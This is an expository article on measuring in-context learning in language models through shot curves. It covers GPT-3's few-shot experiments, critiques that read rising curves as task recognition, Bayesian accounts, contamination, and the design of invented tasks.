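# The number of in-context demonstrations as a measure of few-shot learning in language models

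## Demonstrations in the prompt and the curve they produce

A large language model is a program that predicts how a given piece of text, the prompt, continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. There are two broad ways to get a model to do a particular task. One is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on solved examples of the task. The other is to leave the weights unchanged and specify the task in the prompt with an instruction, a few solved examples, or both. A solved example in the prompt, made up of an input and its answer, is called a demonstration.

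Text that has followed a pattern three times usually follows it a fourth time. A model that predicts text well therefore tends to treat the last, unsolved case in a prompt like the solved cases, or demonstrations, above it, and its answers often improve with more demonstrations. Improvement that comes from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. Researchers measure it by scoring the model's answers at several demonstration counts and plotting the scores against the counts.

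### One task at three shot counts

The measure became known through a task in which the model removes stray symbols from a word. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put a random punctuation mark or space between every two adjacent letters of a word and asked for the original word. The prompts below use their instruction with new words.

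```
k = 0
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
m a!r.k/e t =

k = 1
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
g.a!r d/e n = garden
m a!r.k/e t =

k = 3
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
g.a!r d/e n = garden
w!i n.t/e r = winter
b/r.i!d g e = bridge
m a!r.k/e t =
```

In all three cases the correct continuation is "market". The number of demonstrations is the shot count, k. A prompt with k = 0 is zero-shot, one with k = 1 is one-shot, and few-shot covers anything up to some dozens (Brown and colleagues stretched it to 100), while many-shot prompts hold hundreds or more. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write the general form as a string of text pieces joined end to end:

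prompt(x, D_k) = I + T(x₁, y₁) + … + T(x_k, y_k) + Q(x)

Here I is the instruction, D_k is the set of k demonstrations, T is the template that lays out one demonstration's input and answer, and Q lays out the question x. At k = 0 only the instruction and the question remain. Each demonstration adds roughly the same length to the prompt, so the amount of text a model can take in at once limits k. GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations on most tasks.

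The shot curve is the model's score as a function of k. When the score is accuracy, it has a simple definition:

A(k) = the average, over test questions x and draws of D_k, of [1 if the model's answer to prompt(x, D_k) is correct, otherwise 0]

*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the question not be among the demonstrations, because otherwise the model could copy the answer.

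The model's weights are the same at every point on this curve, so if the experimenter deletes the demonstrations, its accuracy returns to the k = 0 level. Each point comes from separate runs with fresh prompts, whereas an ordinary learning curve follows one learner through time. Brown and colleagues put the word "learning" in quotation marks when they explained that their curves involved no updating of the model. The term in-context learning has stuck anyway, and it covers any improvement that the prompt causes, by whatever mechanism.

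### The GPT-3 experiments

In 2020 the standard way to get a language model to do a task well was to fine-tune it, typically on thousands or tens of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how well a model could do without fine-tuning. They trained eight models of the same general design, ranging from 125 million weights to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and tested them zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot on several dozen tasks. For each test question, they usually drew new demonstrations at random from the task's training set. Where a task had separate development data, they tried a few values of k on that data and used the best one for the final test, so a "few-shot" score in the paper is often one selected point on a shot curve.

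Most of the tasks were existing benchmarks, but the team built five word-manipulation tasks, each with 10,000 common English words, to test whether GPT-3 could learn an unfamiliar operation from examples. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in per cent, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

| Task | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 100 | Share of the total gain from the first demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
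| Remove inserted symbols | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 | 63% |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 | 53% |
| Solve an anagram, first two and last two letters in place | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 | 55% |
| Solve an anagram, first and last letter in place | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 | 49% |
| Reverse a word | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 | no real gain |

On symbol removal, accuracy rose by about 59 points between zero and 100 demonstrations (the paper's running text gives the score at 100 as 66.9% rather than 67.2%). The first demonstration added about 37 of those points, and the other 99 together added about 22, or roughly a fifth of a point each. With 10,000 test words, the sampling error on each score is about half a point, so the choice of test words cannot explain the shape of the curve.

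In the symbol removal task, the first demonstration corrects a misleading instruction. At k = 0, GPT-3's instruction was to "unscramble the letters", a sentence Brown and colleagues also used for the anagram tasks, but in symbol removal the letters are already in the right order. A person given this instruction would also do much better after one example, without having learned a new skill. It is hard to tell how much of the 37-point gain this correction explains. Brown and colleagues plotted the curve with this instruction and with no instruction, but a comparison with an accurate instruction would have been more informative.

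"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" calls these plots "in-context learning curves" and takes the steeper curves of larger models to show a better ability to learn a task from the prompt. With 100 demonstrations, the smallest model removed the symbols correctly 0.11% of the time, the model with 6.7 billion weights 11.0%, the one with 13 billion 27.3%, and GPT-3 67.2%. The one-shot scores in the paper's appendix show that, on this task at least, GPT-3's advantage over the 13-billion model came mostly from the first demonstration. It raised GPT-3's score by 37 points and the smaller model's by at most 6.62. The other 99 demonstrations added similar amounts, 21.8 points for GPT-3 and 20.7 for the 13-billion model.

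Brown and colleagues gave two reasons for saying that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". The model could rarely do them zero-shot, and the tasks are so artificial that they are unlikely to appear in the training data, "although we cannot confirm this with certainty". The second reason does not seem to depend on the prompt's wording.

 The first is weaker, because a low zero-shot score under a misleading instruction need not mean that the model lacked the ability.

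GPT-3 did no better at reversing words with 100 demonstrations, even though the rule takes one line to state. The model receives text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, so it has difficulty accessing the spelling inside a chunk. The flat curve could mean that GPT-3 failed to infer the rule, or that it inferred the rule but could not apply it.

Brown and colleagues also averaged results across 42 benchmarks and found that few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did, widening the gap between them. The paper's introduction describes this as "perhaps suggesting" that larger models are better at learning from context. The plot's caption omits the "perhaps", though the paper warns elsewhere that the average is not a rigorous benchmark.

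Scores on individual tasks change less regularly than the average as demonstrations are added. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% one-shot and 86.4% few-shot, while the smallest model fell from 42.7% zero-shot to 22.0% few-shot. On WiC, where the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 demonstrations, no better than chance.

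Brown and colleagues did not claim to know why the scores rose. In a footnote they wrote that their terms were "intended to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training, which researchers still dispute. Later in the paper they suggested that the answer varies by task. They considered unscrambling words a good candidate for a task learned from scratch, but thought GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training.

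### What people use shot curves for now

These curves are often used to compare models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that take both images and text, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, at seven shot counts from 0 to 32. The larger models gained more and were still improving between 16 and 32 shots. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses curves from zero to eight shots to compare ways of building a model, and *MachineLearningLM* (2025) extends the comparison to hundreds of demonstrations. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) ranks the video model Omni 1.1 above Seedance 2.5 as an in-context learner, partly because its error is lower on most tasks and partly because it improves more consistently with added examples, although a model can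 have either advantage without the other.

Other people plot the curve to choose a value of k, which requires no theory of what happens inside the model. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials* (2025) reports that Mistral Small improved up to 40 examples and then levelled off, and the researchers then used 40 with every model they tested. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) settles on 10 for algebra problems, for the same reason.

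A value of k that works well for one model may not suit another. Dwivedi and Soni tested five models, most of them small and none recent, on sorting news articles into four topics. The best shot count was 0 for two models, 2 for another two and 8 for the fifth. They used only 200 articles, and some of these differences are within the noise, but others are not. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.525 with no demonstrations, 0.865 with one and 0.553 with eight. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports that on a dataset of science questions, three models' scores barely changed as examples were added, while two others improved.

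Demonstrations can also be used to study generalisation, by inventing a rule and testing whether the model can infer it. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, for instance by swapping addition and multiplication, and the model has to work out the change from examples. Accuracy is around 20% with no examples because the ordinary answer is sometimes still right. For example, 2 + 2 is still 4 after the swap, since 2 × 2 is also 4. GPT-5's accuracy rose as it was given more examples and levelled off at around 32 examples, while two very small models learned nothing from the prompt.

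Breslow and colleagues wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight binary digits. They presented the strings as decimal digits to Qwen3, a language model, and as DNA letters to Evo2, a model trained on genomes. In both model families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so each doubling added about the same amount. They concluded that in-context learning does not depend on human language.

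### From a rising score to a claim about generalisation

The same upward curve can support opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues showed models edited pictures, such as a peacock with three legs, and asked how many legs the animal had. Without demonstrations, the models often answered "2", the correct number for a normal peacock. Sixteen demonstrations raised the largest model's accuracy by 27.2 points on edited pictures but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model could already count legs but had been relying on what it knew about peacocks, whereas Brown and colleagues had taken a steep rise from a low start as a sign that GPT-3 was learning something new.

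Getting from "the score rose" to "the model generalises from examples" takes several steps, and each can fail even if all the earlier ones hold:

1. Accuracy rose with the shot count, by more than it would have changed with a different draw or a different order of demonstrations.
2. The demonstrations helped through what they show about the task, and not only by showing how to write the answer.
3. The pairing of inputs with answers mattered, so that demonstrations with wrong answers would have helped less.
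4. The model did not already have the mapping from inputs to answers. For symbol removal, Brown and colleagues' case for this rests on the low zero-shot score and the oddness of the task.
5. The model inferred a rule that also gives correct answers on cases unlike the demonstrations. The symbol-removal curve cannot establish this, because the test words and the demonstrations came from the same procedure.
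6. The model would do the same with other rules in other tasks, and a model with a steeper curve would do it better.

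## What a rising curve could mean: recognising a task or learning one

People mean different things when they say that a model "learns in context". *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term when a model seems to pick up a new task from its prompt, although Brown and colleagues defined it more broadly. Anyone who runs or judges a few-shot test should therefore first write down which claim the curve has to support.

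### Four claims and the curves they predict

Suppose a model classifies film reviews more accurately with 16 demonstrations than with none. The table lists four conclusions someone might draw, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it would mean here | What the curve should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations help | The model sorts more reviews correctly with demonstrations than without | Higher at some k than at k = 0, in any shape |
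| The model recognises a known task | The labels "positive" and "negative" reveal that the task is to judge sentiment, which the model could already do | A rise until the task is clear, then a plateau at the model's existing skill; a clearer instruction lifts the start but not the plateau |
| The model learns a new mapping | The experimenter picked "7" for praise and "2" for complaint by tossing a coin, and the model picks up the assignment | A start near chance, then a rise for as long as further demonstrations add information about the mapping |
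| The model infers a general rule | The label depends on whether the reviewer mentions the film's ending, and the model also applies this to book reviews | A rise on cases unlike the demonstrations as well as on similar ones, perhaps a sudden one when the last rival rule drops out |

How long the curve should rise depends on how much there is to learn. With two labels there are only two possible assignments, so a perfect learner can identify the right one from a single demonstration, and its curve is flat from k = 1. If the reviews came from 20 equally common genres, each with an arbitrary code, a perfect learner shown random reviews would have seen about 64% of the codes after 20 demonstrations and 95% after 60. A curve that flattens early may therefore still reflect learning. The calculation further down shows that recognition alone can also produce a long, slow rise.

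### The fiftieth sum

The best-known objection to reading GPT-3's curves as learning came within days of the paper. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) complained that nearly all the GPT-3 paper's graphs plotted scores against model size and only two plotted them against the number of demonstrations. One was the symbol-removal curve. The other showed scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, which rose with the first demonstration and then stayed nearly flat. The blogger saw little sign in it that the model learns as it goes. The graph had no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the small later changes were more than noise.

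GPT-3's prompts for the arithmetic tests held 50 solved problems, and nostalgebraist considered two ways the model might be solving the next one. It might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text and need at most a hint that the task is arithmetic. Or it might be able to work out any formal system from examples. Then the 50 problems would be useful because they would fix the meaning of the plus sign, but the model should also cope with "fake arithmetics" in which the plus sign means something else. That would be a remarkable ability, and nostalgebraist doubted that the paper was meant to claim it. If the model already knows how to add, the fiftieth correct sum adds almost no information to the first 49. It rules out only odd systems, such as ordinary addition in which "52" stands for 37.

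GPT-3's scores do not fit this account neatly. On three-digit addition, Brown and colleagues reported 65.5% accuracy with one demonstration and 80.2% with 50. They tested 2,000 problems, which puts the sampling error at only about one percentage point, so the other 49 demonstrations must have helped. They took the result to mean that adaptation to the task mattered, "or at the very least recognition of the task".

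The blogger who raised the objection also offered a possible explanation, writing as nost (2021) in *larger language models may disappoint you*. A language model trains on text by thousands of people, many of whom get things wrong, so predicting that text well includes predicting the mistakes. Fifty correct sums in a row are much better evidence of a careful writer than one correct sum is. On this view, the model learns from the later demonstrations how reliable the writer is, but nothing about addition.

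The artificial word tasks are a better reply to the objection, because GPT-3 had probably never encountered them in training and its symbol-removal score kept rising after the first demonstration. nostalgebraist found that curve "more impressive" than the SuperGLUE one but was not persuaded, and thought the paper had no theory of what its synthetic tasks measured. nostalgebraist was more impressed by a different experiment, in which Brown and colleagues defined invented words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and GPT-3 used them sensibly in sentences. The meaning of an invented word cannot come from training, so GPT-3 must have taken it from the prompt. But the prompt gave that meaning as a definition rather than through demonstrations, and the paper reports only a handful of sample outputs, with no scores at different shot counts.

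Many commenters on the post rejected its view that few-shot results were confusing and numerically unimpressive. Some argued that GPT-3's weights are the same with and without demonstrations, so its gain on arithmetic must come from a general ability to find patterns in the prompt. But recognising a familiar task does not change the weights either, so the argument fails. The fake arithmetics are a better test, and GPT-5's gains on MatheMagic, a benchmark of altered arithmetic, come close to providing one. Later models can therefore do at least some of what nostalgebraist found hard to believe in 2020, but that does not make GPT-3's curve for ordinary addition evidence of the same ability.

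Later, nostalgebraist judged that the post "holds up well in hindsight" and still endorsed most of its criticisms, but withdrew some side remarks, including the complaint about the model's name, and admitted to having missed that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting as a practical method. The 2021 draft put the central point more clearly. A few-shot score depends both on whether the model can guess which task the prompt calls for and on whether it can do that task, and readers tend to credit any improvement to the second. GPT-3 cannot have learned French from 100 pairs of sentences, nostalgebraist argued, so in translation the examples must be helping in some other way.

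### Belief shifting among known tasks

The idea that demonstrations help a model guess the task has a mathematical form. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one kind of content. A short biography gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that predicts such text well has to infer from the opening what kind of document it is in, and the same inference works on a prompt. After lines stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, the model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Its prediction is an average over the tasks it knows, weighted by how strongly the prompt points to each:

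p(answer | prompt) = sum over known tasks t of p(answer | t, prompt) × p(t | prompt)

In the simplest case, demonstrations change only the last factor, the probability the model assigns to each possible task. The account is called Bayesian because this probability follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Prompts differ from ordinary documents in ways that add noise to the model's inference about the task. A biography, for example, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the error still falls to the lowest possible level as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, provided that each demonstration distinguishes the right task from the others by more than this noise. They then trained small models on artificial text from five sources, each representing a task, and gave them up to 64 demonstrations.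 Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, even though every prompt came from one of the five training sources. When the prompts came from five new sources, the models failed.

Model size also affected scores. In one version of the experiment, with 64 demonstrations, a 4-layer model scored 60.2% and a 16-layer model scored 84.7%. A larger model can evidently score higher from the same demonstrations even when there is no new task to learn, which weakens the case that GPT-3 outperforms smaller models because it is better at learning.

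Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to a finite number of demonstrations and to models that have learned their training text imperfectly. In their analysis, the probability of the prompt under a wrong task, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, and shrinks faster when the tasks produce more distinct text. This holds even with randomly flipped labels, because the inputs alone can identify the task. They concluded that in their setting in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

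The proof assumes, however, that the right task is already in the mixture the model trained on, with at least some minimum probability. Wies and colleagues left tasks outside the mixture as an open question. The theorems show that recognition alone is enough to produce a rising curve, but whether real models also do something more is an empirical question.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is choosing between two tasks it already knows. If the right task is in force, each correct answer has probability 0.8, and under the alternative it has probability 0.4. Every demonstration shows a correct answer, which is twice as likely under the right task, so every demonstration doubles the odds in favour of that task. If the model starts with a belief of 0.01 in the right task, then after k demonstrations:

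```
odds = (0.01 / 0.99) × 2^k
belief in the right task, b = odds / (1 + odds)
probability of the next correct answer = 0.8 × b + 0.4 × (1 − b)
```

The table gives the results, together with those for a model that starts with a belief of 0.5, as it might after a clear instruction.

| Demonstrations | Belief, starting at 0.01 | Probability of next correct answer | Belief, starting at 0.5 | Probability of next correct answer |
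|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The probability of a correct answer starts at 0.01, barely changes over the first four demonstrations, then rises steeply and levels off at 0.80. The model could already do both tasks at the outset and got no better at either, even though the curve looks like slow learning followed by rapid improvement.

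With the clear instruction, the curve starts at 0.60 and has almost finished rising by the fourth demonstration. It is the same curve moved about 6.6 demonstrations to the left, since it takes about 6.6 doublings to raise odds of 1 to 99 to even odds. The total gain is half as large, 0.20 instead of 0.40. Ranking the two prompts by how much the demonstrations added would therefore put the worse one first. Comparing two models this way can lead to the same mistake, since a curve can be flatter just because it starts higher.

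The curve's shape also reveals little about whether a model is recognising a task or learning one, because recognition alone can produce different shapes. If a correct answer were 100 times as likely under the right task, a single demonstration would raise the model's belief in that task from 0.01 to 0.50, and the curve would jump and then flatten, much as GPT-3's did on SuperGLUE. The shape also depends on the scoring method. If each question had two possible answers and the model always gave the more probable one, then with the original numbers it would get every question wrong with up to five demonstrations and every question right with six or more, even though its belief rose smoothly throughout.

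### The same effect in translation

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, found a real case where a higher starting score flattened the curve. They had GPT-3 models translate French into English with two prompt layouts, one copied from the GPT-3 paper and one that just put "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" before the translation. The scores below are for the larger of their two models and use BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

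| Layout | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the GPT-3 paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

Ten demonstrations added 9.2 points with the simple first layout and 0.1 with the second, which scored higher at every shot count. One demonstration with the simple layout lowered the score, apparently because the model took the example for part of a continuing story. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that demonstrations mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned.

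In a follow-up experiment that nost describes, the blogger janus examined the bad zero-shot answers. Often the model had produced a blank line or another French phrase instead of attempting a translation. An average over good translations and non-attempts can look like uniformly mediocre translation. An experimenter can distinguish the two by separately recording how often the model attempts the task and how good its attempts are. If only the attempt rate rises with k, the demonstrations are helping the model recognise the task but not perform it better.

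The translation result covers only one task, and Reynolds and McDonell could not run as many demonstrations as Brown and colleagues, who reported a score of 38.3 with 64 demonstrations on the 13-billion-parameter model. Reynolds and McDonell believed they were using the same model, but none of their prompts scored that high. Perhaps many demonstrations add something that a well-chosen layout does not. But Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce the original one-shot score (they got 24.1, not 31.4), so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

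### What the strong reading assumes

It takes at least five assumptions to interpret a rising curve as the learning of a new mapping and its height or steepness as a measure of that learning.

- The mapping is new to the model. It is not enough that the test questions are new. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for their three-digit problems and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, so the model can hardly have memorised the answers. It had still met addition.
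- The format is constant. If the zero-shot prompt differs from the others in its layout or instruction, the first step of the curve includes a format effect. In the translation test, the change of layout alone was worth 14.6 points at k = 0, more than ten demonstrations added under either layout.
- The demonstrations are representative draws from the same source as the test questions. Hand-picked clear cases can make the curve steeper than random ones would, and a run of demonstrations that all have the same label says little about the other labels.
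- There is room to improve. GPT-3 scored 99.6% on two-digit addition with one demonstration, so the rest could add at most 0.4 points. There can be a barrier at the bottom too, as with GPT-3's flat curve for word reversal.
- The longer prompt does no harm. In some of the artificial tasks of Xie and colleagues, a few demonstrations made accuracy worse than none, and it recovered only as more arrived. They suspected that the unnatural layout was a distraction. Where this happens, the curve shows a gain minus a loss.

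Prior knowledge and a changing format make the model seem to learn more from the demonstrations than it did. A score near the ceiling or a prompt length that hurts performance can hide learning, so a flat curve needs as much explanation as a steep one.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

The distinction between recognition and learning, assumed so far, is open to doubt. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define recognition as what a model can do from the demonstrations' inputs and labels without knowing which label belongs to which input, and learning as picking up a new pairing. Yet they concede that a model may learn the new pairing by tracing it back to concepts from its training, and that this could count as "an advanced form" of recognition. In the Bayesian formula, if the list of known tasks includes every possible assignment of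 labels, then learning an assignment is the same as recognising one entry on that list.

A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a test, devised by a researcher named Rong, in which the prompt paired sports with animals, vegetables with sports and so on. GPT-3 did almost perfectly, and it needed the correct pairings to do so. This looks like learning, but the post suggests that a Bayesian account might explain it if the model combines familiar categories with a familiar operation such as swapping labels.

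One way to test this idea is to compare models trained on few tasks with models trained on many. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did this with small models that they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly which tasks each model had seen. In one experiment, each task was an urn with a certain mix of coloured balls, and the model had to predict the next ball drawn. They compared the models with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor is based only on the urns from training, and the generalising predictor is based on every urn that the training set could have included.

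Suppose, for example, that the training urns were 20% red or 80% red, and a new urn is 70% red. Both predictors start by giving red a probability of 0.50. After ten balls, seven of them red, the memorising predictor is at 0.80 and stays there as more balls are drawn. The generalising predictor, if it began by treating all proportions as equally likely, is at 0.67 and moves towards 0.70. Both follow Bayes' rule and improve with evidence, but only the generalising predictor converges on the right answer.

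The trained models behaved like one predictor or the other, with a fairly clear boundary between the two. More variety in the training tasks pushed them towards generalising, but at intermediate levels of variety, longer training pushed them back towards memorising. In Wurgaft and colleagues' theory, a model's output is a weighted average of the two predictors, so the difference is one of degree. It still has a measurable effect, but only on tasks outside the training set. The experimenters knew which tasks those were for these small models, but nobody has such a list for a large commercial model.

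Studies of language models point to at least two separable parts of in-context learning: recognising a task and learning one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies two groups of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. Removing one group destroyed the model's ability to recognise the task and its labels, while removing the other mainly reduced its accuracy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models in which they compete more are worse at in-context learning. Pan and colleagues found that only task learning improved with more demonstrations, and only in larger models.

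These results are evidence against a single, undivided ability. They do not rule out the Bayesian view, since one inference can have two stages, first narrowing down the possible answers and then choosing among them, and different heads could handle each. Someone testing a model can leave this open and report only which parts of the task were new to the model. In Rong's test, the pairing of sports with animals was almost certainly new to GPT-3, while the sports, the animals and probably the operation of swapping labels were not.

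## Choosing tasks the model cannot already do

Most few-shot tests use standard benchmarks, which come with questions, answers and published scores for comparison. But a well-known benchmark is also the kind of task that a model is most likely to have seen in training or to do well without help, in which case it has little left to learn from demonstrations.

### Ceilings, floors and tasks seen before

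COPA is a 2011 set of reasoning questions about the more likely cause or effect of an event. Li and Flanigan's *Task Contamination* (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a 2022 descendant of GPT-3, on 100 of these questions. The model got 93 right with no demonstrations and 96 with some. It had almost no room to improve, so its nearly flat curve is not evidence about its ability to learn. Experimenters can detect this problem by running the model zero-shot with the best instruction they can write, one that names the task and lists the permitted answers. If the model already scores near the maximum, the task is unsuitable.

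A model can also stay near chance at every shot count because it lacks a skill that the rule requires, as perhaps happened when GPT-3 had to reverse words. The experimenter can check for this by stating the rule in the prompt and asking the model to apply it, and by separately testing each component skill, such as copying a string, counting its characters or adding numbers. If the model fails even when given the rule, the experimenter cannot tell from its shot curve whether it could have inferred the rule.

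For an invented rule, two runs without demonstrations show roughly how much demonstrations could raise a model's score. One run explains the answer format but withholds the rule, and the other states the rule. If a model scores 52% on a yes/no task without the rule and 90% with it, demonstrations that convey the rule could add about 38 points. If it scores 52% and 55%, the task is too hard for measuring few-shot learning, however the score changes as demonstrations are added.

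Contamination is harder to detect. Li and Flanigan distinguish test data contamination, where the training data contain the test questions and their answers, from task contamination, where they contain other solved examples of the same task. Task contamination gives the model practice before it sees the first demonstration. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only have to apply a familiar pattern. A search of the training data for the exact test questions would find no contamination in either model.

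### Datasets older and newer than the model

Li and Flanigan looked for task contamination by comparing the release dates of datasets with the dates of models' training data. They tested 12 models, five from the GPT-3 series and seven open ones, on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and newer in the other 56. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label.

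Models beat the baseline much more often on the older datasets, both with and without demonstrations. The newer datasets were not harder in general, since the accuracy of models fine-tuned on them was unrelated to release year. Li and Flanigan also prompted the models to produce training examples of each task. In 51 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was newer and the model produced no such examples. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairs.

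Demonstrations still raised scores on the newer datasets, often by a lot, but the scores tended not to rise above the baseline. The table gives some of the paper's results in per cent.

| Model | Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | SST-2, film reviews (2013) | 0.3 | 91.7 | 50.9 |
| GPT-3 | StrategyQA, yes/no questions (2021) | 31.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-J | CREPE, questions with false assumptions (2023) | 16.5 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
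| OPT | FOMC, central bank statements (2023) | 11.5 | 49.4 | 49.4 |

GPT-J gained 56 points on CREPE but only reached the baseline, and three other models also ended exactly there. Most likely, the demonstrations got all four to answer with a permitted label, but each then gave the same label every time. On a plot without the baseline, this would look like rapid learning. GPT-3's 0.3% on film reviews without demonstrations must also reflect invalid answers, because random guessing would score about 50%. Its 91.7% with demonstrations does show skill at judging sentiment, but this was a familiar task long before OpenAI finished collecting the model's training data in 2019.

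The study has several weaknesses. Some test sets were small. On the 229 StrategyQA questions, one GPT-3 model scored five points above the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant. A dataset released late can also be contaminated. FOMC's creators had tried their questions on GPT-3 models before publishing, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then trained on those questions. They also found a correlation of 0.88 between how many examples of a database-query task a model could reproduce and how accurately it did the task. But a stronger model might be better at both, and they did not settle how large contamination's effect was. All 12 models are now long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can learn from a prompt, though it is still a good reason to distrust few-shot gains on old benchmarks.

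Later evidence on release dates is mixed. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published scientific findings, found no consistent advantage for findings that predate the model's training cutoff after controlling for difficulty. An agent running on GPT-5 scored 61.8 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 61.6 on easy tasks from after it. These were long research tasks rather than few-shot tests, and the error margins were wide, but the results show that models do not always have a measurable advantage on older tasks.

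A contaminated task can produce either a steep shot curve or a flat one. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) cites Golchin and colleagues' finding that where demonstrations beat zero-shot prompting, performance correlated very strongly with memorisation. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) relies on the opposite effect. Examples from a dataset usually help a model predict other items from it, but they help less, or even hurt, if the model has memorised the dataset.

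A newer dataset may also contain new questions for an old task. *LUMOS* (2026) uses an unseen test of maths problems that follow the same templates as the training problems, with the names and numbers changed.

LUMOS filtered the questions further for another of its tests, and warns that this biased the set towards questions the models get wrong. In a few-shot test, that kind of filter can make accuracy rise with k even if the model learns nothing from the demonstrations. Suppose a model guesses at random on yes/no questions, and the experimenter keeps only those it got wrong at k = 0. Its zero-shot score on the remaining questions is 0%. With demonstrations in the prompt, it guesses again and scores about 50%. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the questions with one model and testing another, or by also reporting results on the unfiltered set, as LUMOS does.

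### Four kinds of invented task

The surest way to get a new task is to make one up. The table shows four common kinds, with an example of each.

| Kind | Demonstrations | Question and answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial string task | planet → paee; garden → gree | market → mree | Keep letters 1, 3 and 5, then repeat the last one |
| Formal language | 0110100 → 1; 10010 → 0 | 0101 → 1 | 1 if the number of zeros is even |
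| Invented function | (4, 1) → 10; (2, 5) → −4 | (3, 3) → 3 | Three times the first number minus twice the second |
| Fictional words | dorvi plemu = red cup; dorvi kastu = red door; grelo plemu = blue cup | grelo kastu = blue door | Each invented word has one meaning |

Artificial string tasks are easy to generate in any number, and a program can check the answers, but they depend on spelling, to which models have only indirect access. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) avoids this problem by taking an existing task and replacing some of its whole tokens with others according to a random cipher. In one version, each token always has the same replacement, so a model could infer the cipher from the demonstrations, while in the other the cipher cannot be reversed. The paper measures learning as the difference between the scores on the two versions, which largely cancels out the effect of prior knowledge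 of the original task.

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules. The experimenter can control how complex the rules are, how long the strings are and how far the test strings differ from the demonstrations. However, these tasks are less realistic, since real tasks rarely consist of classifying meaningless strings, and knowledge of the world doesn't help a model classify them.

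With invented functions, the experimenter can calculate how much a good learner could learn from the same examples. A linear function of ten numbers has ten unknown weights, so ten exact examples are generally enough to find them by least squares, the standard fitting method. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on linear functions. They treated each function's weights as a direction in space and trained each model only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well only on functions like those in training, but when it was larger, they could handle every direction, including those they had never seen.

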